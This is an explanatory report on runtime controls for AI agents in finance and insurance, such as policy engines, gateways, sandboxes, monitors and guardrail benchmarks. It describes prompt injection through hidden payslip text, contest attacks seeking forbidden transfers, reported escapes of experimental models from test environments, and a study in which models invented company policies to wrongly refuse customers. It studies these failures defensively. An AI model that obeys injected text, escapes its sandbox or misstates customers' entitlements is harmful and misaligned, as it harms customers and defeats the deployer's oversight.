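# Runtime security controls for AI systems in finance, insurance and other regulated sectors

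## What runtime controls and sector compliance regimes are

A runtime control is software that checks, blocks, alters or records what an AI system does while it is in use. Banks, brokers and insurers use these controls because attackers target their AI systems, the systems make mistakes, and the firms are legally accountable for how they treat each customer. A sector compliance regime is the body of laws, official expectations and inspections that applies to one industry, such as banking or insurance.

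Security researchers and compliance specialists have mostly written about runtime controls and compliance regimes separately. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe running into this gap when they built an AI system to check applicants for a consumer credit product. They learned from the security literature how someone might attack the system, but not what they would have to prove to an auditor after it had acted.

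### A loan application

Suppose a customer applies to a bank for a personal loan and uploads two payslips, a bank statement and a copy of a passport. The bank's system is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. On its own, the model only produces text, so it can summarise the payslips if someone pastes them in, but it cannot look up a credit record or send a letter.

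An agent is an AI system that uses a language model to plan and to take actions through software tools. It works in a loop. When a bank uses an agent to review a loan application, the surrounding software gives the model the application, the bank's instructions and a list of available tools, one of which fetches credit reports. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format containing the tool's name and the applicant's details. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then requests another tool or ends by recommending that the bank approve the application, refuse it or pass the file to a loan officer.

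After a model requests a tool call, other software could inspect the request and stop it before the tool acts. Guda and colleagues found that agent frameworks, the ready-made software for building agents, do not include this check by default. Unless the bank adds one, the call runs without inspection.

The bank in this example is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own business. The developer is the company that trained the model, and a third company may have sold the bank the agent software. The applicant has no dealings with either of these companies, and the bank is accountable if the refusal letter is wrong.

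AI agents appeal to banks because they are fast. Guda and colleagues replaced a process that combined fixed rules with manual work, handled about 100 cases a day and took two to three days for a typical case. With agents verifying documents, pulling credit data and determining which extra checks the policy required, about four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week. Guda and colleagues reported these figures for an institution they do not name, and its records are confidential, so nobody outside can check them.

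### Before release, in use and afterwards

Much of the work to make an AI system safe happens before any customer encounters it. The developer trains the model, the bank tests the agent, perhaps on several thousand old applications with known outcomes, and a committee approves it for use. These steps address how the system behaves in general.

A runtime control acts on each case as the AI system handles it. For example, it can confirm that a tool call requests only the current applicant's credit report before the system receives the report. Some runtime controls screen text, some apply explicit rules to proposed actions, and others remove personal data or keep records. Even well-tested systems need these controls because conditions change after testing. An attacker may write a new kind of deceptive document, or a bank may change its lending policy.

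Later review is the third stage. A reviewer samples closed files, looks into a complaint or compares outcomes across thousands of applicants. Some faults only become visible across many cases. For example, a single refusal rarely reveals that an agent treats one group of applicants worse than another. Review comes too late to prevent the decisions it examines, and it depends on what the runtime controls recorded.

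### The main hazards

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction, such as a line of white text on a payslip with a command to mark the income as verified. Data leakage occurs when customer data reaches a person or place it should not, which can easily happen when a bank sends whole documents to a model on another company's servers. An agent has excess permissions when it can reach more data or tools than its task requires. A model can also produce wrong or unlawful output without an attack, for example by misreading a figure or recommending refusal on a ground that the law forbids. An outage stops the work when the model's supplier has a failure or the bank has to switch the agent off.

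Guda and colleagues trace excess permissions to their institution's system for granting access, which treated every user as an employee with a job description. The system could not tie a credential to one agent's narrow task, so the agents ran on general-purpose accounts with far broader rights.

### How large banks used and secured AI in 2026

These hazards grew more pressing in 2026 as banks gave agents more to do. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported that by July major US banks were assigning agents to jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. According to *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans* (Holland, 2026), JPMorgan Chase had built out its internal AI platform, LLM Suite, to support 1,000 business applications by October.

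In the autumn, several large and mid-sized US banks tightened their controls after a series of incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environments and got into the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that the banks were separating their own agents from critical systems, restricting the agents' credentials, and keeping test environments apart from daily operations. One source said banks were also limiting how long an agent can keep working and planning how to continue operating if they have to shut one down. Because the sources are anonymous, the article is better evidence that banks are tightening controls than of how far any one bank has gone.

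Agents that customers bring with them are a different problem. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *You don't want rogue agents*) that the bank turns away agents that try to enter with a customer's own banking credentials, but supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through open banking providers. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, within a week, four of the biggest US banks had taken the same position, that outside agents may see accounts but may not move money on their own. Because the bank does not deploy such an agent, it cannot build a check into it and can only control its access.

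### How a sector compliance regime works

Some demands on a firm in a regulated industry are more binding than others, and the firm needs to know which before it spends money on a control.

Binding rules are legal requirements that a regulator can enforce with orders and penalties, and under some of them the customer can also sue. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give the main reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe what the lender considered.

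Supervisory guidance is a supervisor's stated view of good practice. A supervisor is a public authority that continuously oversees licensed firms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for example, supervises national banks in the United States. In September 2018 it joined four other federal agencies in a statement on what guidance is, and it later made the statement part of its rules. Under the OCC's *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, laws and regulations have the force of law and guidance does not. The OCC does not take enforcement action or formally criticise a bank merely because the bank departed from guidance.

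That might suggest that a bank can ignore guidance, which would be a mistake. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, shows why. As the accounting firm KPMG (2026) summarises it, departure from the guidance alone draws no criticism, but criticism does follow when weak risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practice or to a violation of law. A bank that goes its own way may therefore still have to persuade its supervisor that its way is sound. (This particular guidance leaves generative AI and agents outside its scope.)

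Voluntary frameworks are standards that a firm may choose to adopt. Two widely used ones are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Neither binds a firm by itself, but a contract can make it binding. For example, if a software supplier's contract with a bank promises that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, the bank can enforce that promise.

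Examiners and auditors check whether a firm meets these requirements. Examiners work for the supervisor and regularly inspect a bank's files and systems, which the bank must allow. Internal auditors are employees of the firm who are independent of the parts of the business they inspect, while external auditors work for outside firms under contract.

US examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks detailed questions about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report of 12 June cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They asked whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. They also asked banks to map where they use AI in higher-risk work, according to The Standard's *US bank regulators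 ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. For now, the examiners want to understand what banks are doing.

Laws written for AI cover few of these questions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, wrote in May 2025 that financial regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations (quoted in PYMNTS). So the loan agent has to satisfy rules written for human loan officers.

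### Why a control must leave evidence

An inspector wants to know whether a control exists and whether it worked. Suppose the bank has a rule that the agent may fetch a credit report only for an open application. A configuration file and a policy document show that the rule exists, but they would look the same if an engineer had switched the check off for a week in March. Only a record made each time the check ran can show that it was operating when a particular applicant's file went through.

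Keeping logs is not enough to make a decision auditable, as Guda and colleagues discovered. Their system logged its tool calls well enough for engineers to find bugs, but the entries lacked the case number under which the institution filed its decisions. An auditor who started from a refused applicant could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind that refusal. The team had to change every tool to accept the case number and pass it on.

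A clean record of behaviour is also not enough for an auditor, according to the paper. In the deployment it describes, nobody had found an agent misusing a tool, but reviewers still objected to the broad accounts described above because no job required that much access. A log can show that an agent stayed within its task, but the firm has to show that the agent could not have exceeded it, which the auditor checks by looking at the agent's permissions.

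### Security failure and compliance failure

A security failure happens when someone gets a system to do what its owner did not permit, or accesses data without permission, while a compliance failure happens when a firm does not meet a duty, whatever the cause. The two often coincide. If white lettering on a payslip changes the agent's recommendation, the bank has suffered an attack and may also have sent a letter that misstates the reasons for its decision. Guda and colleagues observe that a successful injection in an unregulated chatbot is an incident to contain. A lender must also be able to find and correct the affected decisions, because the letters have already gone out.

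A compliance failure can also occur with no attacker and no loss. For example, the loan agent might rightly recommend refusal because the applicant's debts are too high, but the letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The error doesn't change the outcome, but it still breaches the duty to give accurate reasons, which applies whether or not anyone loses money.

The agent's own monitoring missed the worst failure that Guda and colleagues report. The institution's compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agent could not use the new policy document until a human approved it. This approval step, a control against bad documents, delayed the update, so the agent kept applying the old policy and put applicants through a check they no longer needed. Internal audit classed this as a control gap, although it looks harmless, even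 cautious, from a security standpoint. Guda and colleagues thought it might also raise a question under US law on unfair practices.

Conversely, a control can stop an attack and the firm can still fail in its duty. For example, the bank's screening software might spot the hidden instruction on the payslip and block the file. That stops the attack, but the application is stuck, and the bank still owes the applicant a response within the time that credit rules allow. If no one picks up the blocked file, the bank misses the deadline. If the system turns the block into an automatic refusal, the bank has to give a true reason for it, and "insufficient income" would not be one. The block therefore has to send the file to a person who can finish the case, and record why it did so.

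## How a runtime control works and where it is placed

A runtime control's enforcement point is the place in a system where the control can detect an action and stop it. Actions that take another route bypass the control, so a firm has to choose the enforcement point as carefully as it chooses the control's rules.

### One payment request

Suppose the owner of a bakery emails her bank an invoice for an oven repair and asks it to pay the repair firm $500. The bank's agent handles such requests, and the bank has put eight kinds of control around it. (In practice a vendor often sells several of them as one product.)

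The email first reaches a redaction proxy, a component that removes or replaces personal data before text reaches a model. The proxy swaps each name and account number in the email and the invoice for a label, so the model reads that Customer 1 wants to pay Payee 1. It keeps a record of which label stands for which value and restores the real values when the payment is about to leave. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a similar system built for agents that manage cloud servers. Its target is zero mutual information between the identities and what the model receives, which means that the text gives no clue to who or what is behind a label. This fails if other information reveals the identity, such as an invoice's mention of the only bakery on Harbour Street.

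A guardrail is a runtime control that screens a model's input or output. In this case it checks the invoice for signs of prompt injection and later checks the agent's reply to the customer. Some guardrails match words and patterns, while others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, use a trained model to classify the text. A guardrail can block a message or cut a passage from it, but it does not handle the payment.

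The model now writes a tool call to send $500 to Payee 1. An identity and permission check uses credentials and access rights to establish which agent is making the call, for which customer, and whether they may use this tool. It refuses the call if the credentials and access rights do not match. Some systems verify only the agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one that also ties each authorisation to the user who sent the individual message. Without that link, the bank can confirm that its agent may send payments, but not that the bakery's owner asked for this one.

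A policy engine uses explicit rules to decide whether a proposed action may run. It reads the tool's name, the amount, the payee and any bank records that the rules refer to. This bank lets the agent pay up to $1,000, only to payees that staff have approved, and never twice for the same invoice. The oven repair meets all these conditions. If it failed any of them, the engine would refuse the call or send it to an employee.

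The call leaves through a gateway, a runtime control on the connection between an AI system and its models or tools. The gateway receives the whole request on its way to the payment service and can forward it, block it, or slow down an agent that sends too many requests. A product can be both a gateway and a policy engine, because "gateway" describes where a control sits and "policy engine" describes how it decides. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway, and the toolkit also applies fixed rules to every tool call.

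Throughout, the agent's software runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. The payment service is on the list of permitted addresses, so the sandbox allows the connection. It would block a connection to any address not on the list, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

A behaviour monitor assesses many actions together. It collects log entries and system events, compares them with set thresholds or the agent's usual pattern, and raises an alert when something falls outside them. Forty payments to a repair firm in an hour might trigger an alert even though a single payment would not. Many monitors report actions without blocking them, so the money may be gone by the time someone reads the alert.

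The last control is the stop switch, which halts the agent rather than assessing individual payments. A person or an automatic threshold triggers it, which cancels the agent's credentials, closes the gateway or shuts down the software. It cannot recall a payment that has already left, and it may interrupt others halfway, so that one of the bank's systems shows an invoice as paid and another does not. Staff then have to reconcile the two by hand.

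### What a control can see from its position

Suppose the agent's limit were $100 instead of $1,000. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) works through a $500 charge that exceeds such a limit. A policy engine refuses the charge because it can compare the amount with the limit. A sandbox lets it through because the agent is contacting a permitted address. A model that screens for suspicious requests does not flag it because the payment looks ordinary. This is a worked example, not an experiment, and a screening model that knew the limit might well catch the payment. A sandbox could not, because it does not check amounts or limits. Its strength is containing the damage when a program misbehaves in a way that nobody wrote a rule for.

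In general, a control placed closer to the operating system and further from the model has access to more of the effects of an agent's actions but less information about what those actions mean. Toyoda and colleagues examined this in detail, listing 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, from no controls to enforcement in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every request to open a file or a network connection.

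A gateway can read the full content of a request, including the tool's name and the details the agent supplied. On its own, it is certain to check only one of the 15 routes, or three if the deployer sends all tool traffic through it. A control that uses the agent software's own permission settings checks five and also has access to the session's context. A control in the kernel could in principle check 13, although Toyoda and colleagues found that a real product covered less than its position allows.

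A control in the kernel covers more activity, but in much less detail. For the bakery's payment, it would show that a certain process opened a connection to the payment service, but not which tool or session was responsible, so it wouldn't show whose invoice the agent was paying. The control also has to filter out the activity of every other program on the machine. The bank has to install it on the same machine as the agent, which may be impossible if a supplier hosts the agent.

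*AgentSight* (2025) calls this problem the semantic gap between an agent's intent and its actions. The monitor it describes records the agent's exchanges with the model and events in the operating system, matches them, and uses another language model to interpret the result. This recovers some of the meaning, but the bank then depends on a model's interpretation.

Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as one in the agent's own software and one in the kernel. The bank would therefore enforce the payment limit at a layer where the control can read the amount, and restrict network access at one closer to the operating system.

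### Open Agent Passport and its 53 milliseconds

Uchibeke's paper presents Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checking each tool call before it runs. Each agent has a passport, a signed file that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. The paper's sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day.

When the agent requests a tool, its software waits while an authorisation service runs a fixed series of checks. The service confirms that the passport is active and covers this kind of action, that a set of rules exists for the action, and that the passport's holder has been through enough identity verification. It then tests the request against each rule. If any check fails, the service refuses the request and gives a reason code, for example that the amount is over the limit. It signs a record of every decision. Suspending the passport makes the first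 check fail, which blocks the agent's tool calls.

The rules can only compare values and look them up in lists, so the same request with the same passport and rules always gets the same answer.

Uchibeke reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds, from 1,000 requests in each of several configurations of the cloud service. In every configuration, 99 per cent of requests took no more than 77 milliseconds. These times cover only the work on the service's own computers, so a bank would have to add the time a request takes to travel there and back. A version that ran locally, without a network, was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it had to start a separate Python program. Both *aiAuthZ* and He and Yu repeat the 53-millisecond figure from Uchibeke's paper without confirming it independently. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, the company that develops the software.

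Even with network time added, the delay would matter little to most agents, since a tool call typically takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds.

It is harder to establish how well the check works. In a public contest that APort ran, attackers tried to persuade a bank agent to make forbidden transfers, and all 879 attempts at the highest level failed. But the passport at that level gave the agent no power to pay anyone, so any check that enforced the passport would have had the same result.

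A later and more informative test, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed 4,371 of the contestants' attacks against 14 recent models in a simulated bank. At the three levels where the agent was allowed to pay only some recipients, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. Permitted payments still went through in 25,370 of the protected runs, so the check was not blocking every payment. The 140 failures came from only 24 of the contestants' 790 sessions, so the test provides less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Because every request came from an attacker, the test does not measure how often the check would refuse an honest customer.

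By design, the check evaluates the action and not the content behind it, so a payment to an approved payee passes even if the invoice is false.

### Rules about the order of tool calls

Open Agent Passport evaluates each tool call on its own, but some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, an agent should confirm who a customer is before it opens that customer's records. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) presents Agent-C, a system built for such rules.

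Agent-C keeps a trace, the complete ordered record of the steps in one piece of work. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace. It then runs a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the trace with the new call contradicts the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model propose another.

The rule for identifying a customer uses a condition named Before, which has the form

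∀t [ (call at t is P, and φ₁ holds) ⇒ ∃t′ < t (call at t′ is P′, and φ₂ holds) ]

Whenever the agent calls tool P under condition φ₁, it must already have called tool P′ with condition φ₂ satisfied. In one of the paper's examples, P looks up an order and P′ identifies the customer. Condition φ₂ requires that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to that customer. An After condition requires the agent to do something later, so the solver checks whether the agent could still finish the work within the rules, and Agent-C checks for unmet requirements when the session ends.

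Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 simulated customer service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. They added 34 tasks in which the customer wanted something that the policy forbids, and ran the experiments three times. On the ordinary shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models at the time, followed the policy in 93.0 per cent of cases without Agent-C and in all of them with it. The share of tasks it completed within the policy rose from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent. When the shop's customers wanted something forbidden, the model did it 29.4 per cent of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

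Agent-C gets perfect scores because it does not release a tool call that breaks its rules. Compliance with the shop's policy therefore depends on whether the rules match it. The written policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The paper's formal rule checks whether the refund goes to a gift card, but not whether the card already existed, so the refund tool would have to check that itself.

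Agent-C also takes time. With an open model, Qwen3-32B, an average ordinary task took 480 seconds, compared with 333 seconds for an unrestricted agent.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Instead of writing rules, a firm can have a second model judge whether each proposed action is acceptable. *AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026) compared this kind of model judge with fixed rules on the same actions.

AgentTrust checks the commands, file operations and network requests of agents that do software work. It has 170 fixed rules and an optional model judge, and it returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Yang wrote 300 scenarios, 50 in each of six categories, and labelled each with the correct verdict. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024, working from a short prompt. In the version that combined rules and judge, the judge also assessed every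 action the rules had not blocked, and AgentTrust returned the stricter of the two verdicts.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Safe actions not simply allowed | Dangerous actions let through | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| Model judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| Fixed rules and model judge | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The rules were right more often than the judge and almost 800 times faster, but the judge let fewer dangerous actions through. Using both let almost none through but raised the most false alarms. In a pilot, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80 per cent of the reduction in missed dangerous actions, with about 30 per cent of the extra false alarms.

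The comparison favours the rules, because Yang wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and a newer judge would probably do better. A second set of 630 scenarios showed a similar pattern, but Yang had added rules after seeing which of these scenarios AgentTrust got wrong. The paper also gives the rules' accuracy on this set as 96.7 per cent in one place and 95.4 per cent in another. The scenarios are about software work, so the percentages do not apply to payments.

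Fixed rules are clearly more repeatable than model judges. Yang notes that even with the model's randomness set to zero, the provider does not guarantee the same answer twice. Judges can also disagree widely with each other. In *APort Vault*, two models read the same transcripts, and one recognised 99.1 per cent of the confirmed forbidden transfers while the other recognised 64.4 per cent. Uchibeke used the judges only as a cross-check and counted transfers from the tool calls. A bank that replaced one judge with the other would have a very different control, even though its policy had not changed.

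A repeatable check can still repeat the same mistake. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote fixed checks for an airline booking agent and compared each refusal with the correct handling of the task. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, but the baggage check was right in only 2 cases out of 42. An engineer can, however, reproduce such an error and correct the rule.

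Judges are more flexible than fixed rules, which cover only what their writers foresaw. In Yang's comparison, a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 88 per cent of the dangerous actions. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the request and the current records. It would not work for a policy that requires legal interpretation or human judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's message is a complaint. A judge can at least attempt that, and can work from the policy as written.

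A control that improves compliance can still make a system less useful. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a judge that reads a written policy. With Qwen3-32B on the ordinary shop tasks, DynaGuard raised compliance with the policy from 37.7 to 77.1 per cent, but the share of tasks completed within the policy fell from 25.5 to 9.6 per cent.

Fixed rules are also easier to audit. If the policy engine refuses the bakery's payment, the bank can show the auditor which rule applied and which value broke it, then run the check again. A judge can produce an explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what led to the verdict. If the supplier has since withdrawn the model, the bank may not be able to repeat the check. Banks therefore have good reason to use fixed rules for amounts, payees and the order of steps. A judge is more useful for free text, particularly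 if a person decides the cases it flags.

### When the control itself fails

A control is software, so it can crash, lose its connection or receive a request it cannot interpret. It fails open if the action it was checking then goes ahead, and fails closed if the action stops.

Open Agent Passport fails closed, so the agent cannot use the tool if the authorisation service is unavailable. It also refuses requests with missing or malformed details, which accounted for 173 of the 2,419 refusals in the contest. Operators can choose to fail open during development or migration, and the log records that they did. Reddy and colleagues instead let their airline agent's tool calls proceed if a check breaks down, so that a programming error does not block legitimate work.

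AgentTrust sends an action to human review if the judge is unreachable or the software has an internal error. But by default, it allows any action that matches none of its rules or risk patterns. Deployers should know about this default, which they can change.

For a payment service, both kinds of failure have regulatory consequences. If the bank's policy engine fails open for an hour, every payment in that hour goes out without its check. Some may go to fraudsters or sanctioned people, and the bank will have no record of a check to show its examiners. If the engine fails closed, the bank cannot send the bakery's payment or other customers' rent and wages. It may then miss payment deadlines and owe those customers compensation.

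An insurer faces a similar choice with claims during an outage. Blocking every claim leaves people without money after a fire or an accident, and can breach the time limits that many jurisdictions set for handling claims. Paying every claim means paying false ones, and two customers with the same claim may get different answers because one of them filed during the outage.

Firms can limit these drawbacks by deciding separately for each type of action what happens during an outage. The bank might let the agent look up opening hours, hold payments to new payees, and have staff check small payments to established ones. Holding a payment only helps if someone is available to deal with it, and an outage can send the review team a whole day's cases at once. The software must also be able to refer requests to a person. The Open Agent Passport specification includes this option, but as of March 2026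 APort's own version did not yet implement it, so deployers had to build that step themselves.

A refusal can also leave the agent stuck. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted way to finish. A bank would need to cap the number of attempts and then pass the request to an employee.

The hardest failure to notice is a control that appears to be running but enforces nothing, for instance because it started without loading its rules. Toyoda and colleagues guard against this in their experiments by first sending a request that the control must refuse. They continue only once the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log. A bank could do the same after every restart by sending a dummy payment above the agent's limit.

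## Detecting what finance and insurance forbid

A payment limit is easy to enforce because it is a number. Many other rules in finance and insurance govern what a firm tells people, so a control has to judge whether text breaks them. General guardrails screen for violence, hate, sexual content and crime, but a sentence can break a financial rule without containing any of these.

### Polite sentences that break rules

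A filter for harmful language is not designed to catch politely worded messages that break finance or insurance rules. For example, the assistant on a bank's website might tell a customer, "At your age, I would move half your savings into our bond fund." This is personal investment advice, which in many countries only a licensed firm may give. If the assistant adds that the fund cannot lose money, it has promised a return. An investment bank's assistant might disclose inside information by telling a client that two companies will announce a merger on Thursday. An insurer's assistant might apologise that a policy does not cover burst pipes when it does.

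Whether a statement is lawful can depend on who says it and to whom. The merger date is routine information between two bankers working on the deal. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at the financial data company Bloomberg, describes how duties vary in the United States. Investment advisers must put the client's interest first. Brokers must act in the best interest of an ordinary investor but owe a large institution only a looser duty to recommend suitable investments. A control therefore needs information about who is speaking, to whom and under what licence.

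A control also needs the customer's policy and file to check a statement about an insurance claim. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents 112 customer service cases in eight areas, including health insurance claims. The customer was entitled to what they asked for in 64 cases, and a refusal was correct in the other 48, so the same refusal could be true in one case and false in another. The test first confirmed that a model could identify what the customer was owed, then gave the model a business reason to refuse. Some of the 18 models rarely made false statements, while others made them in several areas without being told to lie. The false statements were often made-up company policies, which sound just like real ones.

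Advice can also build up over a conversation without appearing in any single reply. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study from the asset manager BlackRock, tested whether a language model could detect this. When a conversation built up to an explicit recommendation, the model caught 92 per cent of short conversations and 75 per cent of long ones. When the advice emerged only from the conversation as a whole, it caught 54 per cent of short conversations and 42 per cent of long ones. Showing the model six similar, labelled conversations raised these rates to 83 and 84 per cent. Language models wrote and labelled the conversations, so the results may not carry over to real customers. The study also did not measure false alarms.

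### Lists of what is forbidden

To detect these violations, a firm needs a list of them. Gehrmann and colleagues drew up 14 categories for investment management and capital markets. Some, such as offensive language and personal data, also appear in general lists. Others are specific to finance. "Impartiality" covers advice on what to buy or sell, price predictions and suggestions of which broker to use, and "misconduct" covers inside information, market manipulation and bribery. They left two categories open for the rules of a particular country or product. The list was not written for banks or insurers, which may need categories of their own.

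*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws its list of prohibited behaviour directly from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. A language model extracted the items, and software grouped similar ones. Three senior financial experts then separated overlapping categories, such as illegal fundraising and unauthorised investment advice, and added violations the software had missed. The final list has 11 categories and 35 subcategories, including lending fraud, consumer rights and foreign exchange.

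Tests can differ in how seriously they treat a violation. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, one promise of guaranteed profit reduces the whole conversation's compliance score to zero. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) scores a claim of guaranteed returns as 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A firm that takes a detector from one of these tests also adopts that test's severity ratings.

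A list of rules also has to fit the system's job. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gives sample rules for an insurance information assistant, which forbid it to guarantee cover, recommend specific products or make binding decisions on claims. These rules would be wrong for an agent that an insurer has authorised to settle small claims. That agent's rules would have to permit claim decisions but forbid any that contradict the policy.

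### Bloomberg's test of general guardrails

Gehrmann and colleagues tested four general guardrails against their list. They collected the data in four exercises in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Trained annotators judged that 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs and 772 of the 7,340 outputs violated the list. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag. They ran each guardrail first with its own instructions and then with the finance categories added.

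| Guardrail | Instructions | Forbidden inputs caught | Forbidden outputs caught | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Own | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard | Finance added | 2% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Own | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Finance added | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | Own | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| AEGIS | Finance added | 22% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Own | 10% | 2% | 0.0% |
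| ShieldGemma | Finance added | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

The guardrails missed at least 78 per cent of forbidden inputs when they used their own instructions. Adding the finance categories helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged a third of the ordinary questions. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had fixed the original categories too firmly for new instructions to change.

Almost all the guardrails allowed the question "Should I buy SPY today?", which refers to a fund that tracks the US stock market. A customer may lawfully ask this, and the violation would be in the answer. A firm could therefore allow such questions and check the replies instead, but the guardrails were even worse at classifying replies, which tended to be long and nuanced.

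### Newer tests, including insurance

The guardrails in Bloomberg's study are now old, but later tests also found large gaps. Dou and colleagues had experts label 1,020 pairs of questions and answers in Chinese. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of violations it catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and is 100 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard 3 scored 24 on questions and 29 on answers. GPT-5.1, a general model given the finance list in its instructions, scored 74 and 64. FinGuard, a much smaller model that the team trained on the list, scored 90 and 85. The comparison favours FinGuard, because its training data and the test came from the same process, and the general guardrails did not receive the finance list. Still, the training clearly mattered, because Qwen3-8B, the model the team built FinGuard from, scored only 17 and 23 with the same list.

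Agents can also break rules through their actions. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workplaces with working databases, permission checks and logs, so they could see whether an attack changed the business records. They ran 856 attacks against ten models. The success rate ranged from 6.7 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0 per cent against Qwen3-Max.

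Qwen3-Max did worst in insurance, where 65.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that insurance work leaves more room for manipulation because it involves exceptions, urgent claims and policy interpretation. Their results are weak evidence that insurance is unusually exposed. Insurance was the weakest area for only three of the ten models, although the paper says it was the weakest for most. Averaged across all the models, attacks succeeded 34 per cent of the time in insurance and 33 per cent in risk management. The insurance category also has only four scenarios, and the paper's full list puts automated review of insurance claims under credit.

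The same study tested three guard models on the attacks and on 107 ordinary requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 61.1 per cent of attacks but flagged 29.9 per cent of ordinary requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught only 22.1 per cent of attacks and flagged 12.2 per cent of ordinary requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of ordinary requests (43.9 per cent) than of attacks (37.4 per cent).

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed test for insurance conversations. They simulated 122 conversations with an insurer's contact centre, averaging about 18 turns and three or four violations each. They created each violation by changing one of the agent's instructions, and kept changes whose effects a checking model had missed, which made the violations harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

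GPT-5 caught 83.9 per cent of the turns that broke a rule, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 95.3 per cent. But GPT-5 identified the right rule and verdict at every turn in only 30.0 per cent of conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 51.3 per cent. GPT-5 sometimes demanded exact wording where the rule allowed a paraphrase, and sometimes accepted behaviour that only resembled what the rule required. The rules were company procedures, such as which details to collect from a caller, so the test does not measure how well these models recognise breaches of insurance law.

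Models also struggle to write compliant insurance text. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on insurance knowledge and tasks, and lists writing compliant marketing copy among the models' common weaknesses.

### The guardrails of a Malaysian bank

Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments by chatting with an assistant called Ryt AI. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Every message first goes to a guardrail, a version of the bank's own language model trained on labelled violations. The guardrail returns a verdict, the category of any violation, and a reply for the customer. If the message passes, a second component works out what the customer wants and sends the request to a third, which prepares a payment or answers a question.

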